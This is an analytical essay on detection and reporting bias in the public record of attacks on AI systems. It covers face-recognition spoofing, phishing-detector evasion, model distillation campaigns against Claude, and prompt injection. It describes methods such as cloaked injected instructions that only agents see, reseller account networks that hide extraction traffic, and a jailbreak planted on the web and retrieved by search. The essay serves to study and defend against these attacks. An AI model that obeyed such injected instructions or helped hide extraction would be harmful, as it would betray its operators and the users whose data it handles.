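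In the Shanghai tax case, a prosecution for false invoices led the authorities to the face spoofing, according to Lan Tianming (2021) in a *Xinhua Daily Telegraph* article whose Chinese title begins *Cracking Facial Recognition Has Become an Underground Industry*. Much of the public information about the method comes from the suspects, who said they paid 30 yuan (less than $5) for each person's photograph and identity details. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the pair had been operating since 2018 and prosecutors published a notice of the charges in January 2021, so the scheme may have run for about two years.

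Neither article mentions an alarm from the face check. Lan doesn't say what first drew investigators to the invoices, but an invoice gives them far more to work with than a face check does, because it names a buyer, a seller and an amount that a tax office can compare with real trade. If nobody had looked into the invoices, the face check's log would presumably still list the fake faces as successful verifications.

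The catalogues also misreport the money involved. MITRE (2023) described the $77 million as losses, and AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023) reports that the pair collected that sum. In Lan's article, the figure is the total value of the invoices including tax, more than 500 million yuan. People who sell fake invoices normally earn a small fraction of the face value, and the state loses the tax that the buyers avoid. The pair's earnings and the state's losses were therefore both probably far below $77 million.

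Lan also describes a market for the same tricks. The suspects charged between 25 and 300 yuan to get past an app's face check. Online groups of 100 to 300 members traded methods, and one seller offered a phone for 1,650 yuan that would skip the face check in any app installed on it. A manager at a security company told Lan that some employees paid a hacker 30 yuan a month to clock in for them through a facial recognition app. That kind of fraud leaves no invoice that could expose it, and the employer finds out only if someone notices that the employee is absent. Such cases are unlikely to reach a catalogue of attacks on AI, even if they are common.

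Even when a case reaches a catalogue, one entry can cover many attacks. *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, describes a criminal network in Qingdao that made more than 50,000 moving face videos. Fraudsters used the videos to get past facial recognition and register fake accounts.

### A sensor that misses its target

Unlike the tax office, which had a second source of information about the people it was dealing with, the operator of a military sensor may have nothing to check its output against. If an enemy paints a vehicle so that a recognition model overlooks it, the model's output shows an empty road. Such outputs are usually correct, so the operator has no reason to look at that image again. If the vehicle later attacks someone, the operator learns that it was there, but may well attribute the miss to distance,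 dust or ordinary camouflage.

Counting errors doesn't help much either. Suppose 1,000 enemy vehicles pass a sensor each month and the model misses 5 per cent of them by ordinary error. It will miss about 50 in a typical month, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7

An enemy who uses evasion to hide ten more vehicles raises the number missed that month from about 50 to about 60. Chance alone would produce a total that high about once a year, so even an operator who knew of every miss couldn't conclude that anyone had attacked the model. A real operator would know of far fewer. If the operator learned of one miss in ten, the number of known misses would rise from about five to about six.

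An attacker can also do most of the preparation out of the operator's sight. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers, whom the company links to Russian state espionage, stealing the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days taking it apart and recovered the product's architecture, its hardware list and details of an unannounced product. Anthropic does not say that they meant to deceive the drones, but someone with a working copy of a vision model can test disguises on it for months without sending the real system any images. Anthropic knew of the theft because the hackers were using its model, Claude, in their operations. It therefore had evidence that the drone's users may never have seen.

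### Evasion in the field

The best evidence on how real attackers evade models comes from phishing, in which criminals use fake web pages or emails to trick people into giving away passwords. Security companies train models to recognise the fake pages, often by checking whether a page looks like a well-known brand's site. When a model misses one, a bank, another security company or an intended victim may well report it, and researchers can then collect the misses.

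Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) compared research on attacks on AI systems with practice in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient measures how a model's output changes with each small change to its input. An attacker who has it can find the smallest alteration that produces a wrong answer, and much of the research assumes attackers of this kind. The team reviewed recent papers from leading conferences and presented three case studies from industry. One covered 100 phishing pages the team classed as evasive, and another covered a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. Real phishers got past detectors by restyling a company's name or stretching its logo. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023) announces a talk in which two members of the team went through eleven tactics phishers were using.

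The Norton case in ATLAS, which involves altered logos, may well come from the same study, since two of the six authors worked for Norton. If so, the 100 pages appear in ATLAS as a single entry.

A later study suggests how many more there could be. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, took 15.7 million phishing addresses that banks, internet providers and security companies had reported to an industry clearing house between July 2021 and July 2023. Their software reached 6.1 million of the pages while they were still online. After they removed error pages and thinned out the most common designs, 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands remained. They then retrained seven published detectors on the same list of brands, so that none had an advantage, and ran six of them on the full collection.

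The six detectors missed an average of 38.6 per cent, or about 120,000, of the 312,355 pages that imitated brands they had learned. The best missed 19 per cent and the worst 69 per cent. Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand and found thirteen kinds of visible alteration. One phisher had changed the lower-case "facebook" logo to capitals in a different font. Others had recoloured the logo or removed it, which leaves a logo detector with nothing to compare. Some had removed the login form, because certain detectors treat a page without one as harmless.

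The missed pages should not all be counted as evasion attacks. The phishers had probably never encountered these detectors, most of which came out of research groups. One detector, Phishpedia, missed 25.5 per cent of the pages with its original list of logos and 12 per cent after the researchers added newer versions, so about half its misses were due to an out-of-date list. A phisher who uses a company's new logo may be trying to beat the detector or may just be copying the company's current site, and the page looks the same in both cases. Even an operator who has the page and knows the detector got it wrong therefore can't tell whether anyone attacked the model.

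The collection also has gaps. It contains only pages that somebody had reported, and 61 per cent of the reported pages were offline or otherwise unreachable when the software tried them. Ji and colleagues also kept only designs that appeared more than twenty times. This was a reasonable way to manage six million pages, and the remaining designs covered over 90 per cent of them, but it would have excluded a page that an attacker built once for one organisation.

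Email studies have a similar gap. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) examines messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. All of them had passed the companies' filters, but the sample includes only emails that a recipient recognised, so it leaves out any that deceived both the filters and everyone who read them. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) tested 126 people on phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, and some of the pages deceived most of the participants. User reports are therefore an incomplete list of what filters miss, and the most convincing attacks are the most likely to be absent.

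### Simple tricks and optimised attacks

The attacks in these studies look very different from the ones researchers stage. The *Case Studies Page* that preceded ATLAS has four evasion cases, all of them exercises. In each, the testers used a copy of the model or an automated search to find inputs the model would misclassify. The researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email filter, for example, collected the scores the filter wrote into message headers, trained an imitation of the filter on them, and used the imitation to find emails that the real filter would let through. In Lan's article, likewise, researchers at the Chinese company RealAI computed a pattern for a pair of glasses that unlocked 19 models of phone in 15 minutes, while the criminals used an app that makes faces in photographs appear to blink.

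One explanation is that attackers don't need anything more sophisticated than simple changes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues this for systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't normally see such a model's gradients or send it test queries, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust one freely. Simple changes that don't rely on gradients or test queries are far more practical. The paper also repeats an observation by Apruzzese and co-authors that there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to evade detection.

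That is a good argument about cost, but the lack of evidence for optimised attacks is weaker support than it seems. An optimised attack changes an image too slightly for people to see. Analysts who go through failures by eye, as Ji and colleagues did, will notice a logo in capitals but tend to overlook one with a faint computed pattern. They could only guess why the detector missed the page with the pattern, and an outdated logo list would be a natural guess. The finding that real attackers use simple tricks is therefore itself subject to detection bias.

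Optimised attacks on phishing detectors are probably rare. Phishers work in bulk, their pages last a short time, and they have little reason to optimise attacks against detectors that miss a third of known brands. This argument is much weaker for an attacker with a stolen copy of the model, a single valuable target and months to prepare. Evasion in general happens constantly, but the catalogues contain almost none of it.

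### Model extraction

Copying a model through its online service takes a large number of queries, and the provider can log every one. The provider's difficulty is that each query looks like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of legitimate customers might write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow ability. (Distillation is the general name for training one model on another's answers. Companies do it legitimately with their own models.)

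Anthropic has disclosed two rounds of these campaigns, with the following minimum numbers of exchanges, each a request and its answer.

| Laboratory | Disclosed in February 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
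| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

In the first round, Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts because they sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and in Moonshot's case it matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's queries matched the company's published plans for new products. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services confirmed some of the findings.

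The attackers tried to hide by buying access through resellers who ran large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Alibaba, which Anthropic says ran the largest campaign it has measured, moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Some attempts were still conspicuous. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests that each tried a different way of making Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

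The September column totals about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. Part of the increase is surely real, but Anthropic had also improved its detection software in the meantime, and the two columns cover different periods. The figures for Alibaba show how hard it is to separate real growth from better detection. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, Alibaba must have averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day for the following eight weeks to reach 151 million by the end of July. This is possible, since the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have gone back over its logs and recognised earlier traffic it had missed.

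Some forms of copying are much harder for a provider to detect. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from companies that had logged and resold them. Ordinary users had made the original requests for ordinary purposes, so the pattern of requests showed no sign of extraction. SenseTime also used Claude to write its copying software and monitor the training, which may be how Anthropic found out. If a laboratory had bought the same transcripts but written its own software, the provider would have had very little evidence of the copying.

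Moonshot and DeepSeek also mixed copying with real work by secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and saving at least some of the answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. The customers believed they were using a Chinese model and had no obvious way to notice otherwise. They included someone Anthropic judges was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and an IT operator who handled data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry and whose requests exposed working passwords for a government database.

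Small campaigns are also hard to detect. Anthropic found in its own experiments that copying can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected, so a patient attacker could send fewer queries and be harder to notice. A provider also has logs only for models it runs itself. In one exercise on the *Case Studies Page*, a team at Bosch extracted a model from a device by feeding artificial data to its sensor. Someone who captures or buys such a device can do this in private.

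Outsiders can watch a rival's models improve, but they can't tell how much of the improvement came from copying, and they can't check a provider's account of its own logs. The public record of extraction therefore depends on a handful of companies. OpenAI and Google have published warnings, but the only extraction incident in ATLAS is Anthropic's February disclosure, a single entry that covers three laboratories' campaigns. Anthropic also cites these campaigns in arguing for American export controls on chips.

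### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the easiest of the three to recognise, because the attacker has to write instructions that the model can read, and people can usually read them too. The text may remain in a mailbox, a web page or a code repository long after the attack. Someone who finds an email with instructions for an AI assistant to search for passwords and send them to an outside address can recognise the attack without the assistant's weights or any knowledge of machine learning.

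The text of a prompt injection survives even if the attack fails. Both prompt injections among the ATLAS incidents failed, yet both became public because the instructions were still there to read. But a failed evasion usually ends with the model giving the right answer, so nobody investigates. Researchers can also search the web for injected instructions, which they can't do for a disguised vehicle or a faintly altered logo. These differences help explain why prompt injection is so prominent in the public record. Another reason is that it is easy to stage, and researchers have staged it many times. Real attacks may also contribute, since AI assistants that read email and web pages have given attackers many more places to try prompt injection.

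The catalogues leave out some real attacks. Anthropic's list of methods that opportunistic criminals use includes prompt injection against installations of LiteLLM (software that passes requests to language models) and OpenClaw (an AI agent). Anthropic gives no victims, dates or numbers, so a compiler could hardly make a case study out of these attacks. The list is still evidence, because the company can watch some attackers at work.

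Prompt injection can also leave no trace. An attacker who controls a web page can remove the instructions once an AI agent has read them, or show them only to visitors that appear to be agents. Phishers already use a similar technique, called cloaking, in which they show security scanners a harmless page and victims the real one. Boulila and colleagues had to build a tool to get around it. Unless the agent's operator keeps a copy of every page the agent reads, the instructions are lost.

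The operator also needs a reason to look. Someone may question an injected instruction's effect if the system deletes files or sends data to a strange address, but a user will probably accept an answer that favours one supplier or a summary that leaves out a warning. The malicious text may still be in an email that the user never opened, among thousands of others. Such a prompt injection is about as hard to notice as an evasion, because the user sees only a plausible but wrong answer.

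A researcher who finds hostile instructions on a web page can prove that someone attempted an attack, but can't tell from the page how many systems followed the instructions. To find out, the researcher would need logs from the organisations whose agents visited the page, and those organisations may not know they have anything to look for.

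## How a noticed failure becomes a published attack

After an operator notices that an AI system has failed, someone has to recognize the failure as an attack and disclose it before it enters the public record. Investigators may also try to identify the attacker.

### Telling an attack from an error

Conventional hackers usually exploit a flaw in a program's code, which an investigator can look for afterwards. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, explains that people who attack generative AI can extract information just by changing the meaning of an input. The code runs as its programmers intended, so an analyst has to work out why the model gave a bad answer, and an attack is only one of several possible causes.

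| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Records the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | The input contains odd alterations or hidden instructions, and the failure stops without them | The exact input, any documents the model retrieved, the model version |
| Ordinary model error | The model fails as often on similar inputs that nobody altered | Past error rates |
| Bad training data | The failure affects a whole topic, and the training examples on it are wrong or out of date | The training data and its sources |
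| Poisoned training data | The training examples on the topic are wrong, and someone appears to have planted them | The training data, who supplied it and when |
| Misuse | An authorised user asked for the harmful result | Account history, complete conversations |
| Conventional break-in | Someone stole a password or replaced a file | Access logs, copies of earlier files |

Suppose an AI office assistant sends a customer's file to an unknown address. An analyst gives the same model version the same request and documents, then removes the documents one at a time. If the failure stops when a particular email is removed, and that email contains instructions addressed to an AI assistant, an attack is by far the most likely explanation. If the operator kept only the user's request and the final answer, the analyst can't run this test and will probably blame the model's general unreliability. Intel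 has urged companies to log access to their models, including each request, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

Even good logs don't always show whether an attack works, because models answer partly at random. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Mindgard, a security company, gave a journalist a video of a prompt that made the chatbot Grok produce sexual and violent images. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when the journalist's own outlet tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. That may well be true, and if so, a few failed attempts to reproduce an attack can't rule it out.

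The cause is even harder to establish when a failure begins in training. In *Position: Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) argue that it may be impossible to prove, since the fault could lie in low-quality data, in weights taken from another model, or in the code. Even finding a poisoned example in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned from it. Poisoning that affects only one group of people or objects is particularly easy to mistake for an accident, because models often do badly on some groups even when nobody has attacked them.

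People also disagree about what to call an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wears sunglasses so that a facial recognition system can't identify them. The system's operator might call this evasion, but most people wouldn't call it an attack.

An analyst also has to consider how common attacks are. Suppose one failure in 1,000 results from an attack, and the analyst finds a clue that is 50 times as likely after an attack as after an ordinary error. The odds of an attack are then

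(1 ÷ 999) × 50 ≈ 0.05

which is a probability of about 5 per cent. An analyst with other work to do would reasonably close the case. If attacks really are that rare, this will be the right decision 19 times out of 20. But analysts have to get their idea of how common attacks are from somewhere, and if they get it from the public record, they will underestimate the kinds that seldom enter it. They will then dismiss more of those attacks as errors, which keeps them out of the record.

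Many security teams may not get as far as weighing the evidence. Musser and colleagues, reporting on a July 2022 workshop of security, AI and legal specialists, concluded that many security teams lack the machine learning expertise needed to detect some attacks, and that organisations might therefore have neither the ability nor the incentive to identify and disclose them. Attacks on AI were still mostly a research topic then, but later, indirect evidence is consistent with their conclusion. OWASP commissioned its guide in 2025 to fill a gap in advice for practitioners, and cites a McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. *Mind the Gap* adds that security teams and AI teams often have no clear agreement on who should handle an attack, so each can assume that the other will.

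Outsiders can rarely correct a mistaken judgement later. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, but most contain only basic details such as dates and sources, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database has a scheme for classifying the technical causes of failures, but contributors make little use of such schemes. A researcher would therefore have very little information for identifying attacks that the press had described as malfunctions.

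### Failures mistaken for attacks

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and see an attack where there was none. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that imitate news outlets. The chatbots repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time, according to *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, an opinion article reposted by QOSHE. Some commentators concluded that Russia was "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with propaganda for them to absorb. If the propaganda entered training data, this would be poisoning on a very large scale.

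*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) attributes chatbots' use of Kremlin-linked material to a more mundane cause, data voids. These are topics with so little reliable coverage that a chatbot looking for information finds mainly propaganda. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to an article on the dispute by UTS (2025), an Australian university.

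The two tests used different prompts and chatbots, so the gap between 33 and 5 per cent doesn't measure error in either test. NewsGuard took its prompts from the network's own stories, so it probably tested obscure claims that reliable outlets had never covered. Thirteen prompts are also too few to rule out grooming. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, takes the intermediate view that some chatbot failures are an unintended result of propaganda aimed at people, while others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots.

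When a chatbot cites a propaganda site, I think the default explanation should be a data void, because the chatbot would cite the site whether or not its owner was targeting chatbots.

The Russian sites may be trying to influence chatbots and having little success. To show that the attempt worked, a researcher would have to find that chatbots cite these sites more often than other poor sources on equally obscure topics.

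People also confuse one kind of attack with another. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have put instructions on the web and waited months for a model to find them. When Alibaba released its chatbot Qwen 2.5-Max, Pliny used its search tool to retrieve the instructions and got it to recite obscene lyrics. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that some observers described this as poisoned training data. By Pliny's account it was prompt injection, because the model read the instructions while answering. An analyst could check by turning off the search tool. If the behaviour stops, training data can't be the whole explanation. Someone compiling attacks who trusted the observers would have added a poisoning case to a record that has very few.

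### Naming the attacker

To name an attacker, an investigator has to connect the attack to an account or a machine, connect that to a person or organisation, and often work out who paid them. Anthropic could do this for the laboratories that copied Claude because it had payment details and request metadata for their accounts. Most victims have much less information. For example, nobody has publicly identified the attackers behind a seven-month campaign against Ray, a program for running AI work on many computers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports that they stole sensitive information and used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion in machines and computing time.

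*Mind the Gap* argues that attribution is much harder for attacks on AI than for conventional hacking, because an investigator who can't find the source of a fault can't trace it to a culprit. A skilled attacker makes this harder still by renting machines, buying accounts through resellers and leaving long gaps between the steps of an attack. Someone who poisons web text may have abandoned the account that posted it years before anyone looks.

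An investigator may know the attacker's name and withhold it. A government might do so to protect an informant or an interception method. On its form for reporting conventional attacks, MITRE tells contributors to leave out the attacker's name if they don't know it or can't share it, so a blank could mean either.

The attackers named in the public record are therefore likely to be the more careless ones, or those who attacked a company that had unusually good data and a reason to accuse them. Planners who study only named attackers will probably underestimate what the best attackers can do. Many of the unnamed attackers in ATLAS used fairly simple methods, and the police may not have looked for them, so the lack of a name doesn't mean that a capable state was responsible.

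### Why victims keep quiet

A company that admits it was attacked may lose customers or face a lawsuit. If the attack was on an AI system, the company has further reasons to stay silent. To let others reproduce the attack, it may have to share the model or its data, which are often trade secrets. With conventional software, the vulnerable program is often already public, so a company can describe the flaw without revealing much else. The usual practice with software flaws is also to delay publication until there is a fix, but some weaknesses in AI have no fix, and publishing them could help imitators indefinitely.

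*Mind the Gap* suggests that victims could reproduce the attack on a separate, public model and share the reproduction instead. This would protect their secrets, but it works only if they have correctly identified the cause.

Offering anonymity is another way to get victims to report attacks. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) drew its 32 incidents from earlier reports and newly collected ones. Many of these happened because organisations had not followed standard security and privacy practices. *Mind the Gap* cites the collection as evidence that people reverse-engineer models in practice, and that conventional security incidents are still more common than attacks on the AI itself. This is weak support for the view that the more exotic attacks are missing because they are rare, since the sample is small and a victim who mistook an attack for an error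 could not have reported it, even anonymously.

### AI incidents in company filings

Companies listed in the United States have less freedom to keep quiet. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can penalise misleading statements. In 2018 Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million after failing to disclose a massive conventional data breach.

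Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how well this works for AI. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, then used language models to sort the incidents and the risk warnings in the filings into 24 types. The models agreed closely with human coders on samples of both. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had warned of that type of risk.

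| Had the company warned of this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The bottom row means that in half the cases the company had never warned investors about that kind of harm. It doesn't mean that companies concealed these incidents, since every incident in the study was already in a public database. Almost half of the valid matches in a sample rested on a general warning, such as Microsoft's remark that AI algorithms may be flawed. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7 per cent.

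Companies had given no warning in somewhere between 30 and 42 per cent of cases involving security vulnerabilities, the type that includes attacks on AI systems. That share is lower than average, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies warn mainly about harms that could cost them money. The warnings are often hypothetical. In January 2026, for example, Meta listed prompt injection among the things that might go wrong with AI agents.

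News coverage supplied most of the study's incidents, so large companies in English-speaking countries are over-represented. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because private companies do not file with the SEC. The researchers matched types of risk rather than particular events, relied on language models for the coding, and could not see what an incident had cost. Malicious use of AI, such as deepfake fraud, made up 43 per cent of all incidents but 8 per cent of the matched ones, largely because the records often omit the company whose system was involved. The results are therefore better evidence about accidents at well-known companies than about hostile acts.

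The study also found long delays between the start of a harm and the date a database gave it. Among incidents where both dates were known, the median delay was 117 days, and a quarter had delays of more than 485 days.

### How AI companies handle reports from outsiders

Researchers who find a weakness usually tell the company first, and what happens next depends on the company's disclosure policy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI in their disclosure policies.

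The policies that did mention AI accepted some attacks far more readily than others.

| Type of report | Policies that accept it | Policies that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs that evade a model) | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Companies tend to accept reports of attacks that threaten their property or their customers' data. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argued that weaknesses in a model aren't separate flaws that it can fix directly. These are fair reasons not to pay a reward, but the researcher then has nobody to report the finding to.

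Rejected reports may become public more often than accepted ones. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes a researcher who spent weeks answering xAI's questions about prompt injection in Grok. xAI closed every issue as "Informational", so the researcher published them to warn users. If xAI had quietly fixed the problems, the researcher might have had much less to publish. Piao and colleagues also found ten companies with private reward programmes that only invited researchers can see. A company that handles reports well could therefore have fewer entries in the public record than one that ignores them, though one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

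### Reasons to report too much

Some people, such as academics who need new results, gain from publishing attacks, which pushes the record in the other direction. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) compares the six most studied attacks with the answers of 271 practitioners. It starts from evidence that the threats academics study don't always match the risks companies face. Piao and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Model extraction and inversion (recovering training data from a model) accounted for a quarter of the security papers they reviewed from 2020 to 2024, while model theft and adversarial examples accounted for less than 10 per cent of public incidents. They caution that technical attacks may be missing from the incidents because companies fixed the flaws quietly or never noticed the attacker.

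Security companies sell protection, so they benefit when customers believe that attacks are common. Adversa AI, which sells security testing, called its report on the incidents of 2025 a "bombshell" in its announcement. A Palo Alto Networks survey of 2,800 executives and security staff, published in December 2025, found that 99 per cent of organisations had experienced an attack on an AI system in the past year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such a high figure suggests that the survey defined an attack very broadly. The survey report also recommended better cloud security, which Palo Alto Networks sells.

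Claims like this can enter the catalogues. *AI Adoption Drives Surge in Cloud Security Attacks, Report Finds* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor, covers the same survey. The monitor's software classified one news article as an incident on the grounds that the statistics showed harm had occurred. It classified another, more accurately, as describing only survey findings and no specific event.

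Victims can exaggerate too. A company whose model has embarrassed it in public may find it easier to blame attackers than to admit it tested the model badly.

Over-reporting and under-reporting affect different attacks, so they don't cancel out. Anyone with an account can demonstrate a jailbreak and send a video to a journalist, but a backdoor goes unreported until someone finds it.

### Governments and military systems

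Armed forces have stronger reasons for secrecy than companies. If an enemy disguises a vehicle and a recognition model misses it, the army that owns the model won't want to confirm that the disguise worked. The enemy will also want to keep the method secret so that it can use it again. In the Shanghai tax case, by contrast, prosecutors published the charges and journalists could investigate.

Governments sometimes disclose attacks to warn allies or embarrass an opponent, as Ukraine's computer emergency team did when it reported that Russian hackers had used a language model. But they choose which cases to release, and they are unlikely to release one that exposes a weakness in a weapon.

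Secrecy could therefore explain why ATLAS has no attack on a military AI system, but it isn't evidence that such attacks have happened. There may have been few or none, because jamming a drone's radio or shooting it down may often be simpler than deceiving its vision model. A planner who relies on public sources can't tell which explanation is right, though someone with access to classified reports might be able to.

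### Reporting duties

Legislators have begun to require reports, but mostly to authorities rather than the public. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the rules as of May 2026 and found AI-specific reporting duties only in the European Union, California and New York. The table also includes MITRE's voluntary scheme.

| Rule or scheme | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
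|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | In force |
| California, SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State authorities | In force |
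| New York, RAISE Act | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State authorities | Applies from 2027 |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Volunteers | Incidents, without identifying details | Trusted members | Open since September 2024 |

Because of the European postponement, which the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports before the end of 2027.

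None of these rules requires anyone to publish the individual reports. European reports go to different authorities, and no one is responsible for combining them. As *Mind the Gap* points out, the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, whether or not there was an attacker, so even an authority with all the reports might struggle to count the attacks. The Act also doesn't cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

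Organisations may report attacks more honestly when competitors and journalists can't read their reports. Musser and colleagues found in 2022 that companies had no trusted forum for exchanging information about attacks. MITRE built its scheme to provide one, modelled on a programme through which the aviation industry shares safety data. In favour of publication, Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in public filings. The choice depends on whether the main aim is to learn what happened or to put pressure on companies to prevent it. People outside a confidential scheme can't use its reports to estimate how common an attack is.

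### Five biases in threat reporting

MITRE has long faced similar problems with ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional hacking techniques and the model for ATLAS. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* lists five biases in the public reports that feed ATT&CK, and warns that using these reports to estimate how common a technique is may give misleading results. All five biases have counterparts in the record of attacks on AI.

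Novelty bias means that analysts report new techniques and neglect familiar ones. In July 2025 researchers jailbroke Grok-4 within 48 hours of its release by combining two methods. The same attack on a year-old model would probably not have made the news. The OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025) classifies the jailbreak as an incident with realised harm, although the people who obtained the dangerous instructions were testing the model.

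Visibility bias arises because each organisation can see only some attack techniques. The attackers who took over computers running Ray used a weakness that security scans didn't check for. People disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature, so the scans left it out, and organisations that relied on them had no warning.

Producer bias arises because a few organisations publish most of the reports. One blog, Embrace the Red, supplied enough of the exercises in ATLAS that its author's interests visibly affect the catalogue.

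Victim bias means that some victims are more likely than others to report an attack or to have someone else report it. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 per cent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. Part of this concentration is real, because these companies have enormous numbers of users. But a journalist is also more likely to write about a failure at Google than about the same failure at a small supplier of factory software.

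Availability bias is the tendency to report techniques that come easily to mind. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run reward programmes for many companies, have added OWASP's list of ten leading risks for language models to the categories on their submission forms. This helps companies sort the reports, but a researcher with an unfamiliar kind of attack may file it under the nearest category, and anyone who later counts reports by category will count it as a known kind.

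## How missing cases distort rates and rankings

People use the public record to judge which attacks are common, which are increasing and which attackers don't use. These judgements all depend on the inclusion probability, π. Analysts rarely have good figures for π, but they can calculate how much a given difference in π between kinds of attack would distort a ranking or trend.

### From attacks to published cases

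The number of attacks of a given kind is the exposure (how many systems or uses attackers could have hit) multiplied by the base rate (how often they hit each one in a given period). On average, the number that become public is

published cases = exposure × base rate × π

Suppose 10,000 companies use an AI assistant, attackers hit one company in 50 each year, and one attack in 20 becomes public. The record will gain about ten cases a year. It would also gain about ten if attackers hit only one company in 1,000 and every attack became public. Someone with only the published cases can't tell 200 attacks from ten. Dividing the cases by the number of companies using the assistant doesn't solve this, because the result is still the base rate multiplied by π, the share of attacks that become public.

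Technique frequency, the share of recorded cases in which a method appears, has a similar problem. If attackers use method 1 N₁ times, method 2 N₂ times and so on, then on average

recorded share of method 1 = N₁π₁ ÷ (N₁π₁ + N₂π₂ + N₃π₃ + …)

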